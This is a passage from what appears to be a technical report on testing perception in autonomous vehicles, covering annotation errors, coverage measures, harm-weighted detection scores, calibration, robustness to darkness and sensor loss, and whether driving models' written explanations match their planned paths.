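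KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012, has many missing or inaccurate pedestrian labels. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues asked several annotators to search 1,497 KITTI images for people. They then asked 11 annotators whether each box contained a real human, and another 11 what the person was doing. The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. The researchers found 97 missing pedestrians and 109 with badly placed boxes, counting only clear cases that were at least 25 pixels high and outside the regions KITTI's makers had chosen not to label. By their measure, 18 per cent of labels were missing or inaccurate. The figure rose to 49 per cent when they included every size, every region and less certain cases. Many of the additional people are tiny and far away, and a slow car may not need to detect them.

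Penquitt, Klees and colleagues' *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) extended the same group's work to all of KITTI's main classes and to three other datasets. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60 per cent, but that again includes the regions its makers left out on purpose. Among clear objects at least 40 pixels high, missing labels were 2.4 per cent of the original total and misplaced boxes were 5.5 per cent. For Cityscapes, a dataset of city streets, the figures were 3.6 and 2.1 per cent. Wrong class labels were rarer in both datasets.

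The corrected labels changed which detector scored highest on KITTI. YOLOv8-L, which was trained on the original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 on a standard accuracy score. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth to first among the six detectors. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings remain largely stable. That is a fair conclusion for their two datasets of everyday photographs, but it is hard to reconcile with their KITTI results.

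Collecting 22 judgements for every object in a fleet's recordings would be too expensive, so developers use software to pick out suspicious labels. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool called Fixy, which learns the usual sizes and speeds of objects from existing labels. It then looks for objects that a lidar model tracks plausibly over several frames but no human has labelled. In one 15-second scene that experts had checked exhaustively, Fixy ranked 18 of the 24 unlabelled objects near the top of its lists. The researchers also found errors in 32 of 46 validation scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft, although a commercial vendor had labelled it. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the car.

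Newer tools use models trained on images and text to find annotation errors. *AutoVDC* (2025) reports finding 39 genuine errors in KITTI, including boxes around objects that were almost invisible to the camera. But most such tools can only flag an object that some detector has proposed. In a comparison by Penquitt and colleagues, one detector found 186 of 330 missing or misplaced pedestrians and another found 260. Under looser criteria, up to 66 per cent of the errors went unnoticed. The worst case for a safety test is a pedestrian whom both the annotator and the detector overlook, because finding that person takes another human search or a different sensor.

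Annotation errors limit what a test can establish. Suppose annotators overlook the pedestrian in 2 per cent of 10,000 encounters, and the perception system also misses one in ten of those pedestrians because they are hard to see. The test would fail to count 20 misses, when the requirement allows one.

### Mileage, conditions and combinations

Coverage is how much of a defined set of conditions the tests have exercised. Mileage is the simplest substitute, and it doesn't require anyone to list the conditions first. A fleet that drives millions of miles meets common conditions about as often as its customers will, but high mileage is little evidence that the tests have covered rare ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that public-road driving does not effectively cover rare, complex incidents. Uber had driven the route in Tempe many times before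 its crash there without exposing the flaw behind it.

A developer can instead break the ODD down into factors, such as weather and lighting, and list the possible values of each. *WM-Cov* (2026) defines the coverage of a factor as the number of its values that appear in the tests, divided by the number that could appear. If weather has five values and the recordings contain four, coverage is 80 per cent. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that KITTI was recorded only on sunny days, so its weather coverage would be 20 per cent. This measure is good at exposing values that are missing from the tests, but it counts one foggy image the same as a thousand, so the developer should also set a minimum number of encounters for each value. The developer has to divide factors such as visibility into ranges. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*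 (2026) places tests at the edges of each range before filling in the rest.

Failures often need several conditions at once. Ten factors with five values each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, full combinations, which is far too many to test. Covering every combination of values for two factors at a time is manageable. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. A single test covers 45 of these, one for each pair of factors.

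| What the tests must include | Number to cover | Lower limit on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every triple of values | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every pair, or every triple, of factor values at least once. For ten factors with five values each, a pairwise array needs somewhat more than 25 tests, because 25 tests can cover every pair for at most six such factors. Some combinations are impossible, such as low sun inside a tunnel, and the tester has to remove them before counting combinations.

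Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that every combination of three factors is tested. A set of 40 tests can include at most 40 of the 125 combinations of any three factors. It could easily contain darkness with a bicycle, darkness with no crosswalk, and a bicycle with no crosswalk, but never all three together, which was the combination in the Tempe crash. *M³-Test* (2026) points out that the guarantee also depends on how the factors are defined. If a tester treats "wet night" as one value instead of treating weather and lighting as separate factors, the same number of tests gives a different guarantee.

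Situation coverage divides what the machine encounters in use into a grid, with each cell standing for one situation. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma et al., 2025) applies it to faults and disturbances that degrade a camera image. Its group of "usage" factors contains four with two states, such as whether the camera has been knocked out of place, and two with three states, such as how badly the lens is scratched. That gives 144 combinations, and removing contradictory ones leaves 108. Each remaining combination becomes part of a requirement, such as detecting pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead with a lightly scratched lens.

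The five groups produce 252 rows in total, whereas combining every row of one group with every row of the others would produce about 80 million. The smaller set leaves out combinations across groups. For example, no row combines scratches with low light, because they belong to different groups. The researchers have proposed this method but have not yet tested a perception system with it.

Even a full grid does not show how the system behaves throughout each cell. Li and colleagues point out that coverage is informative only if passing one test implies passing closely related ones. They checked whether an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from its starting point also completes it when the test begins partway through. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested failed this check or a similar one, which tested whether passing a hard test implies passing easier ones. Their tests concerned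 driving decisions, but detectors may be inconsistent too, finding a pedestrian in one foggy scene and missing her in the next. Testers therefore need many encounters per cell to estimate a miss rate.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers have long measured how much of their code a test suite runs. A neural network has little code to cover, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring coverage of its neurons, the small units whose outputs combine to produce the answer. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The rationale is that a neuron that stays inactive in every test may produce behaviour that nobody has examined.

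DeepXplore searches for inputs that both activate new neurons and make similar networks disagree. A disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so the tester can look for errors without labelling the inputs. The generated inputs reached about 34 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3 per cent. These results support the search method, but they don't establish that higher neuron coverage by itself finds more faults.

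Later studies gave reasons to doubt neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 per cent neuron coverage, and reports that faulty behaviour still turned up afterwards. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage measures with the faults that test sets revealed, across 210 combinations of model, dataset, measure and test-set size. One of the more sophisticated measures was positively correlated with faults in only 3 of 30 cases, and the researchers concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. The networks they name, LeNet-5 and ResNet20, are small image classifiers, so the result may not hold for a driving system. But supporters of neuron coverage would need to show that it works better on larger networks.

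*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) tried to repair neuron coverage by measuring how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary together. It reported that this measure correlates substantially with the ability to reveal defects. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that the new measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. If the tester ignores tests that lower the score, the result depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

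Neuron coverage is weak evidence for a claim about safety. A branch of ordinary code often handles one identifiable case, but a network spreads its response to a pedestrian over many neurons that also respond to other things. Tests can activate all of these neurons without including a pedestrian in fog. Neuron coverage may still help a search program generate varied inputs.

### A factor missing from the list

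Coverage of ODD factors avoids these problems, but it depends on people listing the factors. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes one such list that left out differences in clothing. IIHS is a US research organisation that rates cars on how well they brake for pedestrians. In its standard test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. For the new study, researchers dressed an adult dummy in four outfits and moved it across the path of three 2023 cars travelling at 25 mph, under three levels of road lighting.

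The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent. The table gives the average reduction in speed for those two cars with their low beams on.

| Car and added road lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
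| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed at all when the strips were on the limbs and joints, a pattern similar to the one road workers wear so that drivers recognise a moving person. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier night-time evaluation. A test set that varied lighting but always used dark clothing could have reached 100 per cent coverage of its factors without revealing the problem.

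Combinations of clothing and lighting also matter. The jacket helped the Mazda on an unlit road but made it perform worse than black clothing did at 20 lux, so an average over lighting levels would hide the effect. IIHS does not know why the strips made performance worse. It tested driver-assistance systems in three cars, so the results can't show how a driverless car with lidar would respond. A later study, the American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), found that high-visibility clothing did no harm by day. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the vehicle.

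Developers can look for missing factors in accident reports, or ask road workers what they wear. They can also use recordings to test their list of factors. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues, one for how much of the ODD the recordings cover and the other for how much of the recorded driving fits the developer's catalogue of scenarios. Driving that fits no category is a sign that the catalogue is incomplete, but annotators have to notice that it doesn't fit. If an annotator labels a road worker simply as "adult pedestrian" and doesn't record the clothing, the worker will fall into an existing category.

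### Estimating what has not been seen

The Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next encounter will be a new kind of situation, even if nobody knows what that kind will be. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters and 40 kinds of situation appeared once each, the chance is about 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent.

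To see why, suppose a tester removes one of the 10,000 encounters at random and then meets it again. It would look new only if it was the sole example of its kind, which is true of 40 of them. A kind with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of not appearing in *n* encounters. The chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is therefore, on average, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*, is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same. The tester can use the rule without knowing any value of *p* or how many kinds exist.

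At a rate of 0.4 per cent, one encounter in 250 is of a new kind. If the system handled every familiar kind perfectly but missed one pedestrian in ten in encounters of a new kind, it would miss 4 in 10,000 overall, four times what the example requirement allows. The rate is uncertain, because chance could easily have produced 30 or 50 one-off kinds instead of 40, which would make it 0.3 or 0.5 per cent.

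The rule assumes that encounters are independent and that future ones will come from the same mix of places and conditions. Counting video frames instead of encounters badly violates independence. If every encounter supplies ten frames, no kind appears exactly once, and the estimate drops to zero. Moving to a new city changes the mix of places and conditions. The tester also has to sort encounters into kinds consistently. Finer categories produce more kinds that appear only once, which raises the estimate, and a labelling error can create a kind that doesn't exist.

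These assumptions are least likely to hold when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that many kinds are each very rare but together make up a noticeable share of encounters. Driving data show this pattern even among broad classes. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* reports that half the categories in nuScenes account for only 6.9 per cent of the labels. Rare kinds also tend to appear together, as during a carnival or a flood, so they are less independent than common ones. The rarer an encounter is, the more the decision to call it a new kind depends on the person sorting the data.

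A heavy tail also makes extra data less useful. If there were only 1,000 kinds of encounter, all equally common, the chance that the next one was new would be about 0.005 per cent after 10,000 encounters. Suppose instead that the number of kinds seen only once grows with the square root of the number of encounters, reaching 40 after 10,000 encounters and 400 after a million. The estimated chance that the next encounter is a new kind would then fall from 0.4 per cent to 0.04 per cent, so a hundred times as much data would make new kinds only ten times rarer. The estimate also would not show whether the next new kind was a harmless parade float or a person the car could not see.

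## Measuring perception errors by the harm they can cause

Standard accuracy scores weight every perception error equally, although failing to detect a child in the lane is far more dangerous than failing to detect a parked car in a side street. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that weight errors by the harm they could cause, and some have tested whether these scores predict collisions in simulation. End-to-end models need different tests because they may not output object detections.

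### Accuracy scores

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the system reports. Both depend on when a reported box counts as matching a real object. Testers usually decide this by overlap, which is the area shared by the reported box and the object's true box, divided by the total area the two cover. Seen from above, a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide fills 8 square metres. If the detector places a box of the right size a metre too far away, the boxes share 6 square metres and cover 10 in total, so the overlap is 0.6. The KITTI benchmark requires 0.7 for a car, so this error counts as both a miss and a false detection.

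A detector also gives each box a confidence score. If the car ignores boxes that score below a high threshold, precision usually rises and recall falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and the detector proposes five boxes. The table adds them one at a time, starting with the most confident.

| Confidence of added box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
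|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.80 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.40 | No | 60% | 75% |

For each quarter of the recall scale, the tester takes the best precision at that recall or higher. This gives 1, 1 and 0.75, then 0 because no threshold finds the fourth pedestrian. The average precision is the mean of these four numbers, 0.69. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for each class of object.

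Suppose a test set contains 20 cars and 10 pedestrians. Detector A misses two parked cars 80 metres away in a side street. Detector B misses a child 15 metres ahead. Neither makes any other error. A's average precision is 0.9 for cars and 1 for pedestrians, and B's is 1 for cars and 0.9 for pedestrians, so both have a mean average precision of 0.95. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop, with the delay and braking assumed for the earlier stopping distances, so it could have stopped for the child if B had detected her.

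Average precision also can't show whether a system meets a requirement such as at most one miss in 10,000 encounters. It averages over many confidence thresholds, but the car uses only one. Average precision also usually counts objects in single frames instead of encounters.

### Weighting each error

The simplest correction is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance. The child at 15 metres then counts more than five times as much as a car at 80 metres, but a child at the same distance behind a fence would count just as much. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, takes movement into account. It is 1.8 seconds for the child if the car continues at 30 km/h. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) allows for changes of speed and direction by calculating the areas the car and the pedestrian could reach and taking the earliest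 time at which those areas overlap.

Time to collision is ambiguous when applied to perception errors, because a short time means danger if the object is real and needless braking if it is not. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score the two cases separately. Both scores start from the braking the car would need to avoid hitting the object. For an object moving at a steady speed, rearranging the earlier stopping-distance formula gives

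*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*)),

where *v* is the closing speed, *R* the gap and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. If the car at 30 km/h first detects the child at 15 metres, it has to brake at 2.8 metres per second squared. At 8 metres it needs 6.3, which is emergency braking, and at 5 metres nearly 14, which is more than the tyres can deliver. A miss gets the highest value reached while it lasts.

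For a false detection, Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking demand by how long the phantom object persists. In one recording, a phantom stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking demand was never high, but the product was 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h of lost speed.

They applied the scores to three detectors on two public datasets, and between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. On nuScenes, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms were shorter-lived and their total braking demand was a third lower. BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar, reported only 3,440 phantom cars but missed the most real ones, and its misses had the highest total braking demand.

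These totals depend heavily on which objects are counted as ones the car might plausibly hit. The filter Kaul and colleagues use ignores lanes and road edges, so it includes oncoming traffic and cars beyond the kerb. About 90 per cent of the missed cars it marked as critical on nuScenes were outside the driverless car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. A stricter filter kept only 2 per cent of all misses, but could overlook a car about to turn into the lane. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find failures worth examining, not to certify safety.

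In a single weighted score, many good detections of distant cars can also make up for a missed child. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) avoids this by calculating recall separately for objects at each level of collision risk. That seems better for a safety test, for the same reason that a developer should set a separate limit on harm for each scenario.

### Badly placed boxes and runs of misses

The box a metre too far away had an overlap of 0.6, and a box a metre too close would have the same overlap. But only the box that is too far away leaves the back of a car ahead in space that the planner treats as free. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) therefore require a box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. A detector could satisfy this rule by placing every box right in front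 of the driverless car's bumper, which would keep the car from moving, so testers must also measure accuracy.

The timing of misses also matters. A tracker keeps a record of an object for a while after the detector misses it, so one missed frame often does no harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system that approaches a stopped car, loses track of it after nine consecutive misses, and crashes after five more. Two detectors that each miss 14 frames out of 140 both have 90 per cent recall, but if one misses all 14 in a row, the car crashes.

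Conditions such as low sun make misses cluster, so long runs like this are far more likely than they would be if misses were independent. With a 10 per cent chance of a miss in each frame, the chance of 14 independent misses in a row is 1 in 100 trillion. But if a detector that has just missed a car has a 90 per cent chance of missing it again, about a quarter of all runs last at least 14 frames. *Following the Flow* (2026), a study of small-object detection outside driving, reports the longest run of misses for each object. Testers of driverless cars could do the same and compare it with the number of frames in a row that the driverless car can safely miss.

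### Comparing plans

All these scores require someone to decide in advance which errors matter. Another approach uses a planner to determine this. The tester runs the planner once with the true objects and once with the perceived ones, then compares the plans. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), the planner is a network that gives a probability for each position the car might occupy over the next few seconds. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up how far the two sets of probabilities differ at each moment.

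Suppose the planner has two options at a single moment, and with the true objects it gives braking a probability of 0.9 and driving on 0.1. If perception misses the child, these probabilities are reversed, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If perception misses the two parked cars instead, the probabilities stay the same and the divergence is zero.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL broadly agreed with mean average precision but diverged from it at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. Between a stationary car and a slowly moving one, one detector's mean average precision changed only from 0.49 to 0.51, while its PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. However, PKL inherits the planner's faults. If the planner ignored children, PKL would not penalize a detector for missing them.

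### Whether the scores predict collisions

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested this in CARLA, an open driving simulator. They put each of 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car, with the same tracker and planner, and drove it on 36 routes through dense traffic. They then compared each detector's scores with its number of collisions. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison for a score that combines their rule about box placement with the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that accounts for errors in position, size, heading and speed as well as average precision. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with collisions, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

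| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | – |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.770 | – |
| nuScenes score combined with box placement | – | 0.925 |

Schreier and colleagues found that weighting errors by distance or placement predicted collisions better than accuracy alone, while comparing plans did worse. The second result is surprising, because a planner's output should reflect which objects matter to the driving task. But they measured only the distance between plans and did not test PKL. A plan that slows down gently for an object that isn't there may differ greatly from the correct plan without causing a crash.

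With only 16 detectors, small differences in correlation mean little. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.903 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, and the detectors were eight designs, each at two stages of training. Liao and colleagues were also testing their own score. Both sets of results still support using these scores to choose between detectors, particularly because Schreier and colleagues took four minutes to score a detector and three days to drive with it. However, a correlation across detectors does not give the collision rate of any one of them.

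Liao and colleagues also trained an end-to-end model, SparseDrive, to put more weight on the near side of each object. The share of its plans that collided with recorded traffic fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, averaged over ten training runs, but its nuScenes Detection Score dropped by a point. A team that chose models by this standard score would have rejected the improvement. The recorded traffic could not react to the plans, so this is weaker evidence than a closed-loop test.

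### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90 per cent of the boxes it draws with 90 per cent confidence should contain the object it predicts. To check this, testers group boxes by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of boxes that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between these two figures across all groups, weighted by the number of boxes in each group.

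Suppose a detector gives 500 boxes a confidence of 90 per cent, and 400 of them are correct. It gives another 500 a confidence of 60 per cent, and 350 are correct. It is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and underconfident by 10 in the second, so its calibration error is 0.10. But its average confidence and its overall accuracy are both 75 per cent, so a tester who didn't separate the groups would find no error. The groups also have to be large, because the number correct out of 100 boxes at 90 per cent will often vary between 84 and 96 by chance, even if the detector is perfectly calibrated.

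Any component that uses the detector's confidence to decide when to slow down or hand over control depends on good calibration. But calibration checks miss any pedestrian for whom the detector proposed no box, because there is no confidence score to check. A detector can also be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident in low sun, so testers should repeat the check in each condition.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee good driving either. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compared methods of predicting where other road users will go. Two learned predictors had the same calibration error over eight seconds, 0.13, but the planners that relied on them scored 0.55 and 0.79 out of 1 in closed-loop simulation.

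### Bad weather, darkness and lost sensors

In a robustness test, testers run a recorded scene unchanged and then again with fog, rain, darkness or a missing sensor. Keeping everything else the same shows how much the added condition affects the results. Making the condition realistic is difficult. *SparseWAM* (2026) used an image-generating model to turn 400 recorded daytime frames into night scenes and 400 into heavy rain. It warns that such edits can introduce unnoticed errors, such as changes to other road users or the road layout. Edited images also test only the camera. Real fog or rain affects the lidar at the same time, so these tests can underestimate the risk.

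In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) darkened recorded scenes by reducing brightness and colour and adding noise. A separate detector, which had found the chosen pedestrian in every original image, found the pedestrian in 89.9 per cent of the darkened ones. They then gave the images to six end-to-end driving models. With the darkened images, three models planned to drive faster, by 12, 16 and 37 per cent, and to pass 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. Two hardly changed their planned speed. The sixth, the only one with lidar, planned to drive 8 per cent slower and stay farther away.

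An accuracy score would have shown only that the plans changed, not that half the models became more dangerous. The lidar result is consistent with the idea that a sensor with its own light helps at night, but the lidar model also differs from the others in design and training, so its result can't establish this. The darkened images had no headlight glare or street lamps, so they are a poor substitute for recordings made at night.

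A comparison by Liao and colleagues at an intersection near Munich helps show how losing a sensor affects detection. When only objects relevant to the car were counted, a detector using camera and lidar had a mean average precision of 61.9 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent for lidar alone and 28.6 per cent for camera alone. Each version was designed for the sensors it had, so a system that expects both and suddenly loses its lidar could do worse than the camera version.

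An end-to-end model may keep producing plans when it can't see anything. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) blanked every camera image given to four vision-language-action models. The planned positions moved by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 metres. This shows that the models use their cameras, but a safety test would have to check whether the new plan stops the car.

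### Different groups of pedestrians

A perception system may miss some groups of pedestrians, such as children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin, more often than others. To compare groups fairly, testers need encounters at similar distances, in similar light and with a similar amount of the person visible. Otherwise, a detector could appear to do well on children only because most of the recordings of them came from outside schools in daylight. Testers should not, however, match people by their height in the image. A detector may miss a child because her image is smaller, and matching by height would hide that disadvantage.

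Skin tone is harder to study in recordings because annotators can't judge it reliably in a dark image and clothing covers most of the body. Clothing can change the result by itself, as the IIHS tests of reflective strips showed. Testers can separate the two effects by staging encounters in which people with different skin tones wear the same clothes under the same lights.

Suppose a system misses 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers need about 2,300 encounters with each group. If 1 per cent of pedestrian encounters involve a wheelchair, as in the earlier example, testers would need about 230,000 pedestrian encounters from ordinary driving. The numbers are far larger at the much lower miss rates that a driverless car needs.

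A wheelchair user or small child may be slower to get out of the way than other people, so they would face a higher risk even if perception missed everyone at the same rate. To give them the same protection, perception has to miss them less often.

### Testing a model that reports no objects

The usual open-loop test of an end-to-end model measures how far its planned path is from the human driver's. A car's current speed and heading predict its path over the next few seconds so well that a model can score highly while making little use of the cameras. *MOVER* (2026) warns that this information can dominate scores on nuScenes. In *WorldOcc* (2026), Ego-MLP, a simple network that plans from the car's own motion, came close to the best open-loop score, but it deteriorated the most of the models tested when its plans controlled a car in simulated traffic.

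Developers can add an output head, a small extra network that reads the model's internal signals and produces boxes or an occupancy grid. Testers can then score these as they would for a modular system. A correct box shows that the model contains information about the child, but not that the part choosing the path uses it. The model could therefore output a correct box and still plan a path that hits her.

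Probing looks for the information directly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the signals inside a small single-camera model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a dense set of signals as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features formed four clusters, which matched the intended route (left, right or straight on) with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The model receives the intended route as an input, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

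Their tests of vision are more informative. The image by itself explained 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, and its combination with the route and the car's past motion explained another 18.5 per cent. Some features responded when the researchers edited a traffic light or stop sign in the image. Turning individual features up or down changed braking and steering predictably, which is evidence that the model uses them. But a feature that responds to the stop signs in a test may not respond to a faded one, and other signals could still override it.

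### Editing one object

Testers can also remove one object from a scene and see whether the plan changes. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) does this in the CARLA simulator, which can delete each object in turn without changing anything else. The resulting change in driving is a check on attention maps, which show which parts of the input a network weights most but not what caused its decision.

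Yang and colleagues applied the idea to real images of 246 scenes in Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. They erased the pedestrian, filled in the background and compared each model's plans with and without her. To find cases where the car needed to react, they also ran the models with the car's speed input set to 4 or 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of her. In only 15 of those cases (1.9 per cent), the plan made with her in view differed by at least half a metre and gave her at least half a metre more clearance.

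Some models were safe for a reason unrelated to detecting the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive rarely reached her because it planned to cover only half the distance a human driver did. If later training made it drive at a normal pace, it could start hitting her more often. AutoVLA ranked first of the six models on a standard benchmark score over all 783 Singapore scenes, but fifth on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian nearby.

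The 1.9 per cent figure probably makes these models look blinder than they are. The recording car was stationary in most of the scenes, so the pictures contradicted the speeds the models were given, and a 2.5-second plan leaves out later corrections. One of the models had also learned to drive entirely in simulation. But even at the recorded speeds, the models showed genuine avoidance in only 1 of the 53 cases that needed a reaction, which is also 1.9 per cent. The test doesn't prove that the models would hit anyone, but a developer who relies on one of them should have to explain the result.

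### Closed-loop tests and rare scenes

In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the simulated car, which changes what the model sees next, so the test can show which small errors build up and which ones the model recovers from. Scores can also reflect harm. NeuroNCAP, as *PrismAD* (2026) describes it, gives full marks for avoiding a collision and partial marks for reducing the speed of impact. *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) places benchmarks such as NAVSIM between open-loop and closed-loop tests, because they simulate a short plan and score its safety and progress, but other traffic does not react to the car.

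A test result is informative only if the car could have either passed or failed. Li and colleagues give the example of a green light that the car can drive through without changing speed, which can't distinguish careful from reckless driving. At the other extreme, a vehicle may cut in so late that no car could brake in time. A closed-loop pass also covers only the scenes in the test and depends on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones. It doesn't show whether the model recognised the hazard or the car happened to be driving slowly.

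Recent benchmarks concentrate on rare scenes. Waymo's WOD-E2E contains recordings of scenes such as construction sites and unusual intersections, and its scoring relies partly on human ratings of possible paths. Of the three models Gagvani and colleagues compared, theirs had the highest average rating, 7.77 against 7.69 and 7.65, but it led in only 6 of 11 categories. The benchmark is open-loop, so a good rating shows that a path looked sensible at one moment, but doesn't show that the car would have got through the scene.

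### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A VLA model's written explanations can help a tester only if they reflect what determined the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a coherent explanation may be an after-the-fact rationalisation.

Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing the models' explanations and leaving the images unchanged. As a control, they reworded each explanation without changing its meaning. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 was the model most sensitive to what its explanation said. Reversing its stated decision moved its path by 0.64 metres more than rewording it did, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. For AutoVLA, deleting the explanation had a larger effect than reversing its meaning.

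A model that reacts weakly to false text may still be driving correctly. If the text describes a clear road but the camera shows a pedestrian, the model should rely on the camera. But a weak reaction does mean that a tester can't treat the text as the cause of the model's path.

The researchers also compared unedited explanations with the paths that accompanied them. When Alpamayo 1.5's explanation described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's paths matched its explanations in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Part of this gap may arise because the models describe different kinds of manoeuvre. A car that nudges left within a lane that bends right can still end up to the right of its original heading. Measuring movement relative to the lane would show whether this explains part of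 the gap.

When Manalu and colleagues erased the object cited as the reason in a model's explanation, the new explanation no longer mentioned it. This is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new explanation.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) test models with questions about cause and effect. They sort the things the car can see into those that affect its driving now, those that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and those that do neither. They then ask what would happen if one of these things changed, and for some questions they compare the model's path with a reference path for the altered scene. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better did not produce more accurate paths, although a comparison of so few models could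 miss a moderate relationship.

Training might make a model's explanations match its driving more closely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a model for paths that match a human driver's and for reasoning that a second model judges to be faithful. It trains the model on data from the United States and tests it on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany. The test also relies on an AI model to judge faithfulness, so a high score could mean that the explanations have become more convincing to the judge. Removing a pedestrian from the image and measuring how the path changes would be a more direct check.

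## Searching for rare failures in simulation

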